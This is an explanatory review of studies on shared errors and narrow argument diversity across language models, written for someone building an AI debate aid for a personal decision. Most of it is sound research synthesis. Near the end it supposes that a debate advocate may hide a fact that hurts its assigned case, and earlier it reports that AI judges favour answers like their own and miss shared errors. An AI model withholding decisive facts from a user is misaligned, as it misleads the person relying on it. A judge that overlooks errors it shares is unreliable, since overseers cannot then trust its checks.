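Researchers have measured shared errors among AI models in several ways, but the studies below all measured wrong answers, not omitted arguments. None of them gives a value of m for a debate, where a model may know a point and still not raise it. Measuring whether models raise the same arguments takes a different kind of experiment. Still, if models from different providers often get the same things wrong, it would be unwise to assume their omissions are independent.

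*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

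Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, and so did more accurate models. On the first leaderboard, after allowing for accuracy, sharing a company added only about 2 percentage points to the rate of agreement. Raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation added more than 5 points when the other model had average accuracy. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company added nearly 7 points. Choosing another provider should therefore reduce shared errors somewhat, but two strong models may still share many.

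Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. A multiple-choice question often has one wrong option that is far more tempting than the others, and even people with nothing in common might choose it. Random guessing is therefore a low baseline.

Later models also share their mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions without internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Grouping the models by how often they gave the same answers sorted them by ability more than by provider. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was closer to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

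### A measure that allows for accuracy

Simple agreement can make accurate models look more alike than they are. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA that corrects for this. It is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

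The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option, given the probability that each assigns to every option. The expected agreement is the chance that two independent models with the same accuracies would pick the same option if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. The result is 0 if the models agree as often as such a pair would, positive if they agree more often, and negative if they agree less often, with a maximum of 1.

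A builder who knows only which options the models chose can still calculate CAPA. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and give the same answer on 85% of them. Independent models would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. CAPA is then (0.85 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.57, which means the two models agree much more often than independent models with the same accuracy would.

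Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, as did Kim and colleagues. Goel and colleagues also had nine AI judges mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. In a similar test, Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. If a builder asks a third AI model to check a debate for errors, that model could also miss errors it would have made itself.

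### Better models with more of their errors in common

The measures of Kim and colleagues and of Goel and colleagues show how alike two models are, but the formulas for joint misses require the rate at which the models fail together. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) measured this in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, an October study of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Each player followed one of two conventions for interpreting hints. Five language models read the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred which convention each player was using.

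Beaumaster and Schrater compared how often one copy of a model misread a player with how often three copies all misread the same player. The figures below cover only players who received a hint, because the models had no evidence about the others.

| | GPT-5.4-mini (weakest) | Claude Opus 5.5 (strongest) |
|---|---|---|
| One copy is wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three copies are wrong | 16% | 9% |
| All three would be wrong if independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |

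Opus 5.5, the stronger model, made about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but three copies of Opus were all wrong more than half as often as three copies of GPT-5.4-mini. Copies of Opus shared most of their errors. When one copy of Opus misread a player, three others did too 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini.

Beaumaster and Schrater convert such results into a number of independent observers. They ask how many independent observers, each as accurate as one copy, would all be wrong equally often. The answer is

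log(chance that all are wrong) / log(chance that one is wrong)

which gives 1.64 for three copies of GPT-5.4-mini and 1.11 for three copies of Opus 5.5. By the same formula, the two copies in the early-retirement example are worth 1.28 independent advocates.

With these players, Opus 5.5 produced 13 times as much text per answer at its highest reasoning effort, but it was no more accurate and its copies shared errors just as often. Mixing models helped a little. In teams drawn from four different Claude models, every member was wrong 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for three copies of Opus 5.5, even though the mixed teams were less accurate on average.

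Beaumaster and Schrater also prove a limit on how often models fail together. For two advocates from different models, that rate is at most √(p × q), where p is the rate for two copies of the first model and q is the rate for two copies of the second. A mixed pair therefore never fails together more often than two copies of the worse model, though it can do so more often than two copies of the better one, as in the early-retirement example.

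An analysis of human forecasters suggests that shared information matters as well as shared ability. People with the same forecasting training were no more likely to be wrong together than people with different training. Members of the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 15% more often than members of different teams. People may not have joined teams at random, so seeing each other's forecasts may not fully explain the difference.

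### Why more copies eventually stop helping

Running the model more times and pooling everything it raises works well for a point that the model raises half the time, since ten copies would almost never all miss it. It works poorly for the consulting clause. With the invented miss rates above, the pooled list from ten copies would still lack 1.2 of the ten considerations on average, and the clause and the paid leave would account for nearly all of that.

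Sometimes a single cause makes every copy miss a point, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose that this happens with probability c. Otherwise, each copy misses it independently with probability r. The chance that all n copies miss it is

c + (1 − c) × rⁿ

and this can never fall below c. For example, suppose that the search results given to all the advocates lack a particular fact in 30% of debates, and that an advocate who has the fact leaves it out 20% of the time. One advocate then misses it 44% of the time. Two both miss it 33% of the time, and ten all miss it 30% of the time. The only way to get below 30% is to improve the search, or to add an advocate who does not depend on it.

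Eckhardt and Lee found a similar limit for programs that decide by majority vote. If there are inputs on which at least half of all programs would fail, adding more programs cannot bring the failure rate down to zero. In some of their examples, adding programs even made the vote less reliable.

The limit can take effect very early. In November 2026, Fortuna and Bertalanič reported in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* on 15 fairly small models that estimated quantities nobody could be expected to know exactly. They separated the error shared by all of a model's answers to a question from the error that varied between answers. For the typical model, the shared error accounted for 91% of the variance. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the copies' errors had been scattered around the truth, averaging would have reduced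 the error by at least 74%.

The study also supports the assumption behind the formulas. Among copies given the same question and instructions, one copy's remaining error was almost uncorrelated with another's. But some runs used a different version of the instructions, and when Fortuna and Bertalanič did not account for this, the correlation rose as high as 0.65 for one model. The instructions themselves can therefore be a shared cause of error.

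Over three rounds in which the copies read each other's answers and revised their own, the spread of their answers shrank by 93%, while the error they had in common changed by less than 1%. Unlike advocates in a debate, these copies had no assigned sides. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with using copies of each model alone, but no mixture did better than the most accurate model.

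Averaging is a harsher test than debate, because a correct answer from one model gets lost among the others. In a debate, only one advocate has to raise a point for the user to see it. In the Colombian law study, a majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. A user who read all their answers would usually have seen the correct one, though she would still have had to recognise it.

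For several of the questions that nearly every model missed, the models had an identifiable reason in common. One question concerned a 2024 court ruling that Manrique and colleagues believe came too late for the models' training data. Two others asked about a government resolution whose text the models had not received, so the remedy was to supply it.

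## Checking whether different models raise the same arguments

Two models can choose the same wrong answers on a test and still give different reasons for and against something like early retirement. To find out whether they leave out the same reasons, researchers have to ask them open questions and compare the arguments they write. In June 2026, Kim, Chang and colleagues did this in *Argument Collapse* with models from five providers, and compared the models' arguments with what people had written on the same questions.

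### How the researchers compared the essays

The human essays came from two publications that put one question to several invited writers. Room for Debate, a New York Times feature that ended in 2018, supplied 195 debates with 1,039 essays, typically about 350 words long. The Boston Review supplied 61 forums with 448 longer replies. The researchers left out questions whose answers would change within about a year, because the models might know about later events.

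The researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7, without web search, and collected 23,381 essays. For the plain essays, each model received only the question and wrote one essay at a time. For the varied essays, it wrote a set at once, after being told to make the positions and reasons as different as possible. For the guided essays, it received one human writer's main argument, background and tone, and wrote as that person.

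A smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, reduced each essay to one main argument and a list of supporting arguments. It then compared arguments from the same debate in pairs and labelled each pair equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The researchers counted equivalent and strongly overlapping pairs as matches. Two essays in favour of reducing traffic on a street would not match if one proposed bus and bicycle lanes and the other proposed more expensive parking.

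An argument is unique if it matches no other argument in its group. A larger group gives each argument more chances to find a match, so the researchers calculated uniqueness for samples of equal size. In a group of n arguments, one that matches d others has no match in a random sample of m (itself included) with probability

C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The average over all the arguments is the group's unique rate. If two of nine writers make the same argument and the sample size is five, the formula gives 35/70, so each of the two counts as half unique.

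### Five providers, one main argument

For the plain essays, the researchers took each model's most typical main argument in a debate and compared these five arguments per debate with the human writers' arguments. In the New York Times debates, 65.3% of people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the Boston Review forums, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. A model's main argument nearly always matched the main argument of a model from at least one other provider.

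Using only the typical argument hides any variety among a model's own essays, so the gap between people and models is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Editors also chose the human writers, presumably in part because they would disagree, so a random group of people might repeat one another more.

The result doesn't seem to depend on whether the models saw the older debates in training. In the six most recent Boston Review forums, which all appeared after Gemini's training data ended, 84.0% of people's main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models'.

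### What the models found when asked for variety

The varied essays differed more from one another. The share of main arguments that were unique among a model's own essays ranged from 45% for GPT to 82% for Gemini, compared with 61.9% among the human writers. But many of the new arguments were not ones people had made. A single model found only 50% to 55% of the distinct human main arguments in the New York Times debates. All five models together found 73.9% there and 63.1% in the Boston Review forums.

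Five independent models would have found far more of the human arguments in the New York Times debates than these five did. On average, 2.45 of the five models found a given argument, so the average model missed 51% of them. If their misses were independent, all five would have missed about 3.5% of the arguments (0.51⁵), but all five missed 26.1%. By Beaumaster and Schrater's formula for independent observers, the five models were equivalent to about two independent ones.

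The arguments the models shared were mostly the easier ones to find. Together, the models found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that only one person had made. This resembles the invented early-retirement case, in which both copies almost always mention the salary and almost never the consulting clause. The models found 79.0% of the human arguments on questions with two clear sides and 69.7% on open-ended questions, which is mildly encouraging for a debate about a proposition.

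*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting coverage alongside validity, the share of a model's viewpoints that also appear in the human reference set. Otherwise, a model could raise its coverage by producing many arguments that nobody holds. In the New York Times debates, between 47.6% and 60.3% of a model's varied main arguments matched a human one. But a typical debate had only about five human writers, so an unmatched argument might be one that a sixth writer would have made, or a good one that people had overlooked. Coverage is also uncertain, because a list from five writers will lack some relevant considerations.

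### The cleanliness debate

Nine people answered a Room for Debate question about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. The table shows how many of them made each of eight main arguments, and how many of the five models did so in their plain and varied essays.

| Main argument | People (of 9) | Models, plain essays (of 5) | Models, varied essays (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the habits that prevent disease, but stop the anxious pursuit of sterility | 2 | 5 | 5 |
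| Promote hand washing, because it saves lives | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Social change in the 19th century began the obsession, and advertising keeps it going | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Ideas of hygiene differ between cultures and cause misunderstandings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rigid suburban order is futile, and peace comes from accepting mess | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Religious purification is a search for the sacred | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Extreme cleanliness keeps people apart | 0 | 0 | 1 |
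| Americans are inconsistent about hygiene between private and public places | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the plain essays, all five models made the same compromise argument, so someone who asked a second provider's model for another opinion would have got the same one. When asked for variety, four models raised hand washing and four raised the history of advertising. The arguments about culture, suburban order and religion each came from only one of the five models.

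Whether those omissions matter depends on the decision. A school deciding how to reduce illness among its pupils needs the point about hand washing and probably doesn't need the one about the sacred. If its pupils come from many cultures, it may also need to know that families have different ideas of hygiene. The study counts all arguments equally, so its percentages don't show how often the models missed something important.

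Some of the missed arguments were practical. In a debate about overcrowded national parks, one of the four human writers proposed raising entrance fees to reduce crowding and pay for overdue maintenance. None of the five models made this its main argument. All five argued for restricted access and reservations, and none of the four people did.

### Supporting arguments, and essays on opposite sides

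The builder assigns each advocate a side, so the advocate doesn't choose its main argument. Its supporting arguments better reflect what it contributes. Kim, Chang and colleagues compared supporting arguments in 16 debates where at least three people and all five models had made the same main argument. Among people, 41.0% of supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% in the models' plain essays and 22.9% in their varied ones.

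These figures depend on how strictly one defines a match. When the researchers counted only equivalent arguments as matches, 94.9% of the human supporting arguments were unique, compared with 60.6% of those in the plain essays. So the models often built on the same idea with different details, some of which could be useful to a reader.

The guided essays come closest to a debate because each model had a position to defend. When all five models wrote as the same person, only 6.8% of their supporting arguments were unique. So if a builder has already fixed an advocate's position, switching to another provider's model may change few of the advocate's arguments. But the guided instructions also fixed the writer's background and tone, which probably made the essays more alike than an advocate's arguments would be.

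Giving models opposite sides made a much larger difference. In 26 debates, the researchers compared varied essays that strongly supported a proposition with others that strongly opposed it. Two essays on the same side, by models from different providers, shared 60% to 66% of their supporting arguments on average, while two essays on opposite sides shared 12.7%. Essays by people shared 35% to 41% when they took the same side and 6.5% when they took opposite sides.

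This supports having two sides, since the second essay mostly adds new reasons, though both essays may still omit the same consideration.

Some of the overlap between opposing sides arose because both used the same fact to support their conclusions. In a debate about doping in sport, an essay for allowing it argued that drug testing favours rich athletes and countries, who can afford substances that escape detection. An essay against allowing it argued that legal doping would favour rich countries, which can afford better drugs.

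### Shared framing

Models can also share a way of looking at a question, which affects the kind of reasons they look for. In debates with two clear sides, 76.1% of the human essays took a strong position, compared with 63.4% of the plain AI essays. Asking for variety evened out the number of AI essays on each side, but raised the share that took a strong position only to 66.4%. These figures are rough, because the model that labelled the essays agreed with a researcher on only 14 of the 20 they both labelled.

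When asked about Silicon Valley's influence in Washington, all five models took the same middle position, that technology experts improve government services but threaten democratic accountability. Human writers also argued that the industry's lack of diversity keeps it from seeing some citizens' needs, that its lobbying for more work visas costs Americans jobs, and that its influence is no different from that of other innovative industries. None of the models made any of these its main argument, even when asked for variety. The argument about other industries challenges the assumption behind the question.

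The models' supporting arguments were also more general than people's. Human writers cited Hurricane Sandy or proposed cycle lanes physically separated from traffic. On cybersecurity, one person recommended complex passwords and frequent software updates, while a model wrote that the harm from a breach spreads well beyond the company responsible. Kim, Chang and colleagues suggest that training may favour safe, widely acceptable reasons, but they did not test this.

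Assigning sides should remove the hedged conclusions, but it may not make the reasons more concrete. An advocate against early retirement could give the woman sound advice to read the terms carefully, without mentioning that a clause in the agreement might stop her from consulting. A builder who measures coverage has to decide whether this general warning counts as raising the clause. If it does, the score may be high even though the user has learned little.

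### Automatic evaluators prefer common arguments

Kim, Chang and colleagues also tested six automatic evaluators, which are models that score a text or choose the better of two. Providers use such scores in training. In 102 debates, the researchers compared essays whose main argument was unique with essays whose main argument also appeared in another writer's. All six evaluators favoured the essays with shared arguments, in 59% to 75% of debates when people had written the essays and in 62% to 72% when models had. Eleven of the twelve results were statistically significant.

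Common arguments may be better on average, and the study had no human ratings of quality to rule this out. But when a builder has a model write several opening statements and lets an evaluator choose one, the preference for common arguments might lead the evaluator to discard the only draft that mentions the consulting clause.

### Applying the essay results to advocates

The essay writers had no opponent. An advocate in a debate has to find weaknesses in a case it has just read, which might lead it to points it would not put in an essay. It also usually has several turns in which it could raise more points, though it may use them to reply to its opponent.

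Comparing main arguments may also understate what the models would tell a reader. If a person built an essay around entrance fees and a model mentioned them in one sentence, the researchers counted the argument as missed, even though a reader would have seen it. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports a similar effect in models further trained or instructed to be helpful. Their answers vary less from one to the next, but largely because each answer leaves out irrelevant material and combines several views.

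Gemini 3 Flash judged which arguments matched. To check its judgments, two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of main arguments by hand. They agreed with each other on 90% of the pairs, and Gemini agreed with each of them on 93%. Errors can build up when an argument is compared with several others, but they would have to be very one-sided to produce a gap as large as 65.3% against 3.4%. They matter more for smaller differences, such as between a model that found 50% of the human arguments and one that found 55%.

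Other tests give further reason to check a matching model's results by hand. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, found that models overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a text contains and misread concessions. A matching model with these weaknesses could count one consideration twice, or attribute to an advocate a point that the advocate mentioned only to dismiss.

Together, the results are strong evidence that models from different providers tend to choose the same main argument when they aren't told which one to make. They are weaker evidence about how much a debate would leave out, because the study didn't include any debates.

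### Similarity in other open-ended answers

Earlier work compared whole answers rather than arguments. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind people make to chatbots. They converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a page about success and wealth. The researchers warned that combining several models may not produce real diversity if their training overlaps.

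A high similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how two different ideas would score. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, and noted that this was not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured a fairer baseline by comparing answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, so much of the similarity originally reported comes from answering the same request.

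Some of the similarity remains unexplained, because pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as Schaeffer and colleagues' pairs with different ideas. Neither study showed whether people's answers would have been more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that AI had written most of them. A builder who recruits people online to write objections could have the same problem.

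Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. The answers contained 37 different comparisons, including the river, but 26 of them appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. The models could produce less obvious ideas, but mostly did so after the obvious one.

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, included a human baseline. They used three creative tasks, including finding new uses for everyday objects and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. For each task, they measured what share of one group of people's responses had a close counterpart in a second set of responses of the same size. The share was about 89% when the second set came from other people, but averaged 50% to 55% when it came from a single model, even at the setting that made the models' answers more random.

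The models fell furthest behind the human group on unusual responses. Adding more models brought smaller and smaller gains, and the combined set, though larger than the human group, still covered less. Yang and colleagues tested only five fairly small models, and we can learn little about reasons for retiring from a closeness score for fan fiction. But the pattern is the same as in the essays, where a larger pool of models helped most with finding points that were already easy to find.

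### Whether people find their own view in an answer

Researchers can ask people whether an answer represents their views, instead of having a model match arguments. This line of work takes the term "Overton pluralism" from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). The term means that a response presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question.

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 people in the United States and asked each of them three of 60 questions on politics and personal values. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented their view. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar views, and counted a view as covered by an answer if its group rated that answer at least 4 on average.

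On average, a single model covered 39% of the views on a question. The eight models together covered 69%, counting a view as covered if any of them represented it. If the models had missed views independently, the eight together would have covered about 98%. By the same formula as before, they covered as many views as about 2.3 independent models would. These were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the gain from pooling was about as limited as in *Argument Collapse*.

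The measure is stricter than a debate needs, because people rated whether the whole answer represented them. A user can benefit from a single sentence about her father's care even if the rest of the debate is irrelevant to her. For this reason, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead had an AI judge look for at least one clear perspective that matched the person's view.

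The score also depends on how much weight each view gets. On gun control, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six distinct views. An answer that covered only two of them, the most popular (held by 61% of participants) and a mixed position (held by 5%), would score 0.33 if all views counted equally, but 0.66 if each counted in proportion to its supporters. For a personal decision, the weights would instead reflect how much each consideration matters to the user, as in the early-retirement calculation.

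Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so the researchers tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them. When they replaced the human ratings of one model at a time with predictions, the ranking of the models stayed close to the original, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. But on the political questions used for this test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the second-lowest coverage of the eight models in the human ratings and the highest in Gemini's predictions. A builder who relies on such predictions could pick the wrong model.

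Models can also cover fewer viewpoints when the user reveals her own belief. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) found this by comparing models' answers with claims that people had made in about 1,200 Reddit discussions. Advocates with assigned sides may be less inclined to please the user in this way, but the system can easily guard against it by asking the woman about her father's health and her plans to consult, without asking whether she hopes to retire.

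## Getting different objections out of one model

The cheapest way to reduce shared omissions is to keep one model for both advocates and change what happens before they argue. This takes a few extra model requests and some questions to the user, but no second provider. A builder could run the following five steps in order.

| Step | Omissions it can reduce | Omissions it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| List considerations before assigning sides | Points that the proposition's wording excludes, and some that the model rarely produces | Points that the model does not know |
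| Ask for unusual objections as well as likely ones | Points that the model rarely produces, and perhaps some that training discourages | Points that the model does not know |
| Ask the user for missing facts | Points that depend on her circumstances | Points that neither she nor the model thinks to bring up |
| Give the advocates different documents | Points that the model does not know | Points that the documents lack, or that the wording excludes |
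| Draft each side without sight of the other | Points that an advocate would drop in order to answer its opponent | Points that both copies would leave out anyway |

In the early-retirement case, the builder would first ask the model what people should consider when an employer makes such an offer. The model has no side to defend yet, so it can suggest asking for a later leaving date. The builder would then ask it for less obvious points, ask the woman questions and collect documents before assigning sides. Both advocates would receive the list of points. The woman should see it too, so she learns of points that neither advocate uses.

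### Listing considerations first

If a builder asks for one objection in each of 20 separate runs, the model will probably keep raising the salary or the pension, because no run includes the answers from the others. When the model writes a single list, its earlier objections are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared the two approaches using 18 open models and questions that people had put to a chatbot. They collected 50 answers to each question and calculated

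diversity coverage = total quality of the distinct answers / highest total possible with 50 answers

where another model scored the quality of each answer. The best model reached 18.5% when it gave one answer per request and 23.8% when it listed as many as it could. For a model chosen at random, the figure rose from 9.9% to 18.1%. This measure rewards good, distinct answers but does not check them against a list of what matters for a decision, so it is only a rough guide to a debate's coverage.

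The quality of the answers fell as the lists went on. On another set of questions, listed answers were only about a third as long as single ones. Lists are therefore better for finding points than for explaining them, which the advocates can do later.

Asking follow-up questions also helps. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, asked seven models 100 open-ended questions, used another model to extract the opinions from their answers, and measured how much the opinions differed in meaning. Opinions varied more when a model received neutral follow-up questions, such as "What other thoughts do you have on this topic?", than when it answered once.

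### Asking for unusual objections

Verbalized sampling means prompting a model for several answers at once, with a probability for each. The model might list ten objections to early retirement and estimate how likely it would be to give each one. The debate's builder could then look among the unlikely ones for a point the model would normally leave out.

Recent comparisons suggest that verbalized sampling increases diversity mostly by asking for a list of answers, rather than by asking for their probabilities. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o give up to 200 answers to each of 92 questions. Adding probabilities to their own list prompt lowered diversity coverage from 24.8% to 19.6%. With a template that followed the original verbalized-sampling prompt, coverage was 17.5% with probabilities and 16.9% without.

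Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, also found that plain lists often did better, in tests that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They measured the spread of meaning among good answers, which is not the same as coverage. They think their result may differ from earlier ones partly because they collected up to 512 answers per request, compared with about 8 to 32 in earlier work. A builder who wants ten objections is closer to the earlier work, so verbalized sampling may still be worth trying. But as *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) points out, it broadens the model's output without changing the model itself. It may bring out the consulting clause, but it cannot supply a law the model never learned.

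Geng and colleagues' method breaks an answer into a series of choices. For a story, the model might list settings, from which a random number generator picks one. The model then lists characters that suit that setting, and so on. Once the story is set in ancient Rome, the options may include gladiators, who might never appear in a list of complete plots. On everyday chat requests, about 55 answers that Opus 4.8 produced this way were as varied as 256 from plain lists.

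A builder could search for objections in a similar way. The model might list the people early retirement would affect, then what each may need in the next few years. Listing a father who is becoming frail would lead fairly directly to paid leave. The builder could leave out the method's random choice, since she would want to follow every branch. Geng and colleagues tested their method on chat, stories, images and proteins, so its value for finding objections is still a guess.

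### Temperature and personas

Raising the sampling temperature is easier but does less. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. If a token normally has probability p, its probability at temperature T is proportional to

p^(1/T)

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 99% and 1%. At a temperature of 2, these become 91% and 9%. But raising the temperature makes all unlikely tokens more common, and few of them begin a good objection.

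Yao found that raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 barely changed the range of opinions. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), a temperature of 2 made separate conversations unexpectedly alike for some model families. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that one model needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the variety of its training text, and that its output then fitted that text less well. A builder may also be unable to change the temperature, because the commercial models that Geng and colleagues tested do not allow it while the model is reasoning.

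Changing the language a model reasons in may do more to vary its objections. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning in a mixture of languages at temperature 1.0 produced about as much variety as reasoning in English at 2.0.

Giving the model an identity also works better than raising the temperature. In Yao's study, one sentence assigning the model an occupation, such as elementary school teacher, increased variety about 2.5 times as much as the best of four other changes. One of those four, an instruction to consider diverse perspectives, had almost no effect. Adding a name, age, race and location to the occupation did not consistently increase variety further, and it made some models' opinions less varied.

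Adding more personas helped more than making them detailed. When Yao divided 20 personas into groups of five, 59% to 82% of the types of opinion in one group had no close match in another, depending on the model. Random halves of the answers given without personas differed by about 30%. For the retirement offer, a builder might ask for objections from an employment lawyer, a nurse who works with elderly patients and someone who left a company to work for herself. These people need not be typical of the public, since *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) found that the personas that best represent a population may not produce the widest range of ideas.

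Yao's results have an important limit for decision aids because the extraction step discarded factual statements and practical advice, and the two points missing from the retirement debate are both facts. A model playing a lawyer may be more likely to mention clauses that restrict later work, but it still hasn't read the woman's agreement.

Better prompts would help a lot if they made each copy much more likely to raise the difficult points. With the invented miss rates from the early-retirement case, two copies both miss an average of 2.32 of the ten considerations. If prompting lowered each copy's chance of missing the consulting clause and the paid leave from 95% to 50%, that average would fall to about 1.0, lower than for either mixed pair in the example. That drop may be optimistic, because single models in the essay study by Kim, Chang and colleagues still found only about half of people's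 main arguments when told to vary their arguments.

### Drafting each side separately

An advocate that reads its opponent's case before writing its own may spend its turn on the opponent's topics. Yao compared personas that answered alone with groups of five that read one another's answers over three rounds. Detailed personas increased the number of opinion types by 46% when the models answered alone, but by only 15% in the groups.

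Telling the group members to disagree did not widen the range of opinions. In a separate test with one model, Yao told them to bring out genuine differences and counterarguments after the first round. The number of opinions per question rose from 72 to 120, but the number of types of opinion, adjusted for the larger total, stayed at about 57. Yao suggests that a rebuttal tends to stay on the topic of the point it answers.

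In the format that Khan and colleagues used, both advocates write their opening statements at the same time, so neither is influenced by reading the other's. This protection is lost if a builder lets the second advocate read the first one's opening. A builder could also reserve part of each later turn for a point that neither side has raised, but Yao's results give little reason to expect much from this, because an instruction to add new viewpoints during the discussion did not increase the number of types either.

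### Why different information may matter more than different instructions

Even separate drafts will be alike if both copies have nearly the same context, meaning everything in front of the model when it writes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents built on one model began work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic explains that agents differ only in their context, surrounding software and model, so when these match, most of their actions do too. Two advocates have opposite instructions, but everything else in their contexts may be the same.

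Agents told where to look can find flaws that agents choosing for themselves miss. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents shared a forum and chose where to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266. Other agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code, used about a quarter as much computation and found 21, nine of which the larger group had missed.

*DIVERGE* (2026) reports unsatisfactory results from adding requests for variety to systems that answer from retrieved documents, which suggests that prompts alone do little for them. Asking for variety also can't supply a fact that is missing from both the model and its documents.

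In the earlier example of a shared search, each advocate misses a particular fact 44% of the time, and both miss it 33% of the time. If the advocates search separately and the gaps in their searches are unrelated, both miss it 19% of the time (0.44²).

Dividing a fixed set of documents between the advocates can make the debate more likely to miss something. If both have read the retirement agreement and each independently overlooks the consulting clause 20% of the time, both overlook it 4% of the time. If only one has the agreement, the clause goes unmentioned 20% of the time. It is better to give both advocates the agreement, then have one search for pension guidance and the other for accounts by people who retired early.

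### Whether AI groups use facts that only one member has

Giving agents different facts helps only if they bring those facts up. Psychologists study this with group tasks called hidden profiles. The facts everyone holds favour the wrong option, and each decisive fact is held by only one or a few members. Anthropic ran such tasks with groups of four agents, who discussed two options and then voted. In 400 runs per model, groups built on most models chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance because the shared facts pointed to the wrong answer. Groups built on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and a single agent holding all the facts was nearly always right.

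*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) found a similar gap with 65 tasks and 15 earlier models. Groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. In one task, four agents had to choose where to evacuate people. They all knew a town across a bridge had hotels and supplies. Only one agent knew that the river was just below the bridge, and only one other knew that a dam upstream was about to release water. The bridge looks safe unless the agents combine these two facts.

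Li and colleagues then tried several changes with groups of four GPT-4.1 agents, using only three of the tasks.

| Change | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Tell the agents that their information may differ | 37% |
| Tell them to share all their information | 47% |
| Tell one of the four to dissent | 49% |
| Tell two of the four to dissent | 34% |
| Make every agent disclose all its facts at the start | 97% |

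The agents could use the facts once they had them. Their main failure was not sharing them, and even a direct instruction to share everything only partly fixed this.

The agents in these groups were trying to reach a shared decision. An advocate with an assigned side has a stronger reason to press a fact only it knows if that fact helps its case, but it also has a reason to keep quiet about one that hurts. If only the advocate for accepting the offer has read the agreement, the user may never hear about the consulting clause.

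Neither Anthropic nor Li and colleagues tested advocates with assigned sides. The dissenting agents are the closest to such advocates, but they had no fixed answer to defend and still belonged to a group that had to decide. The results therefore don't show how often trying to win would lead an advocate to reveal a decisive fact or to hide one.

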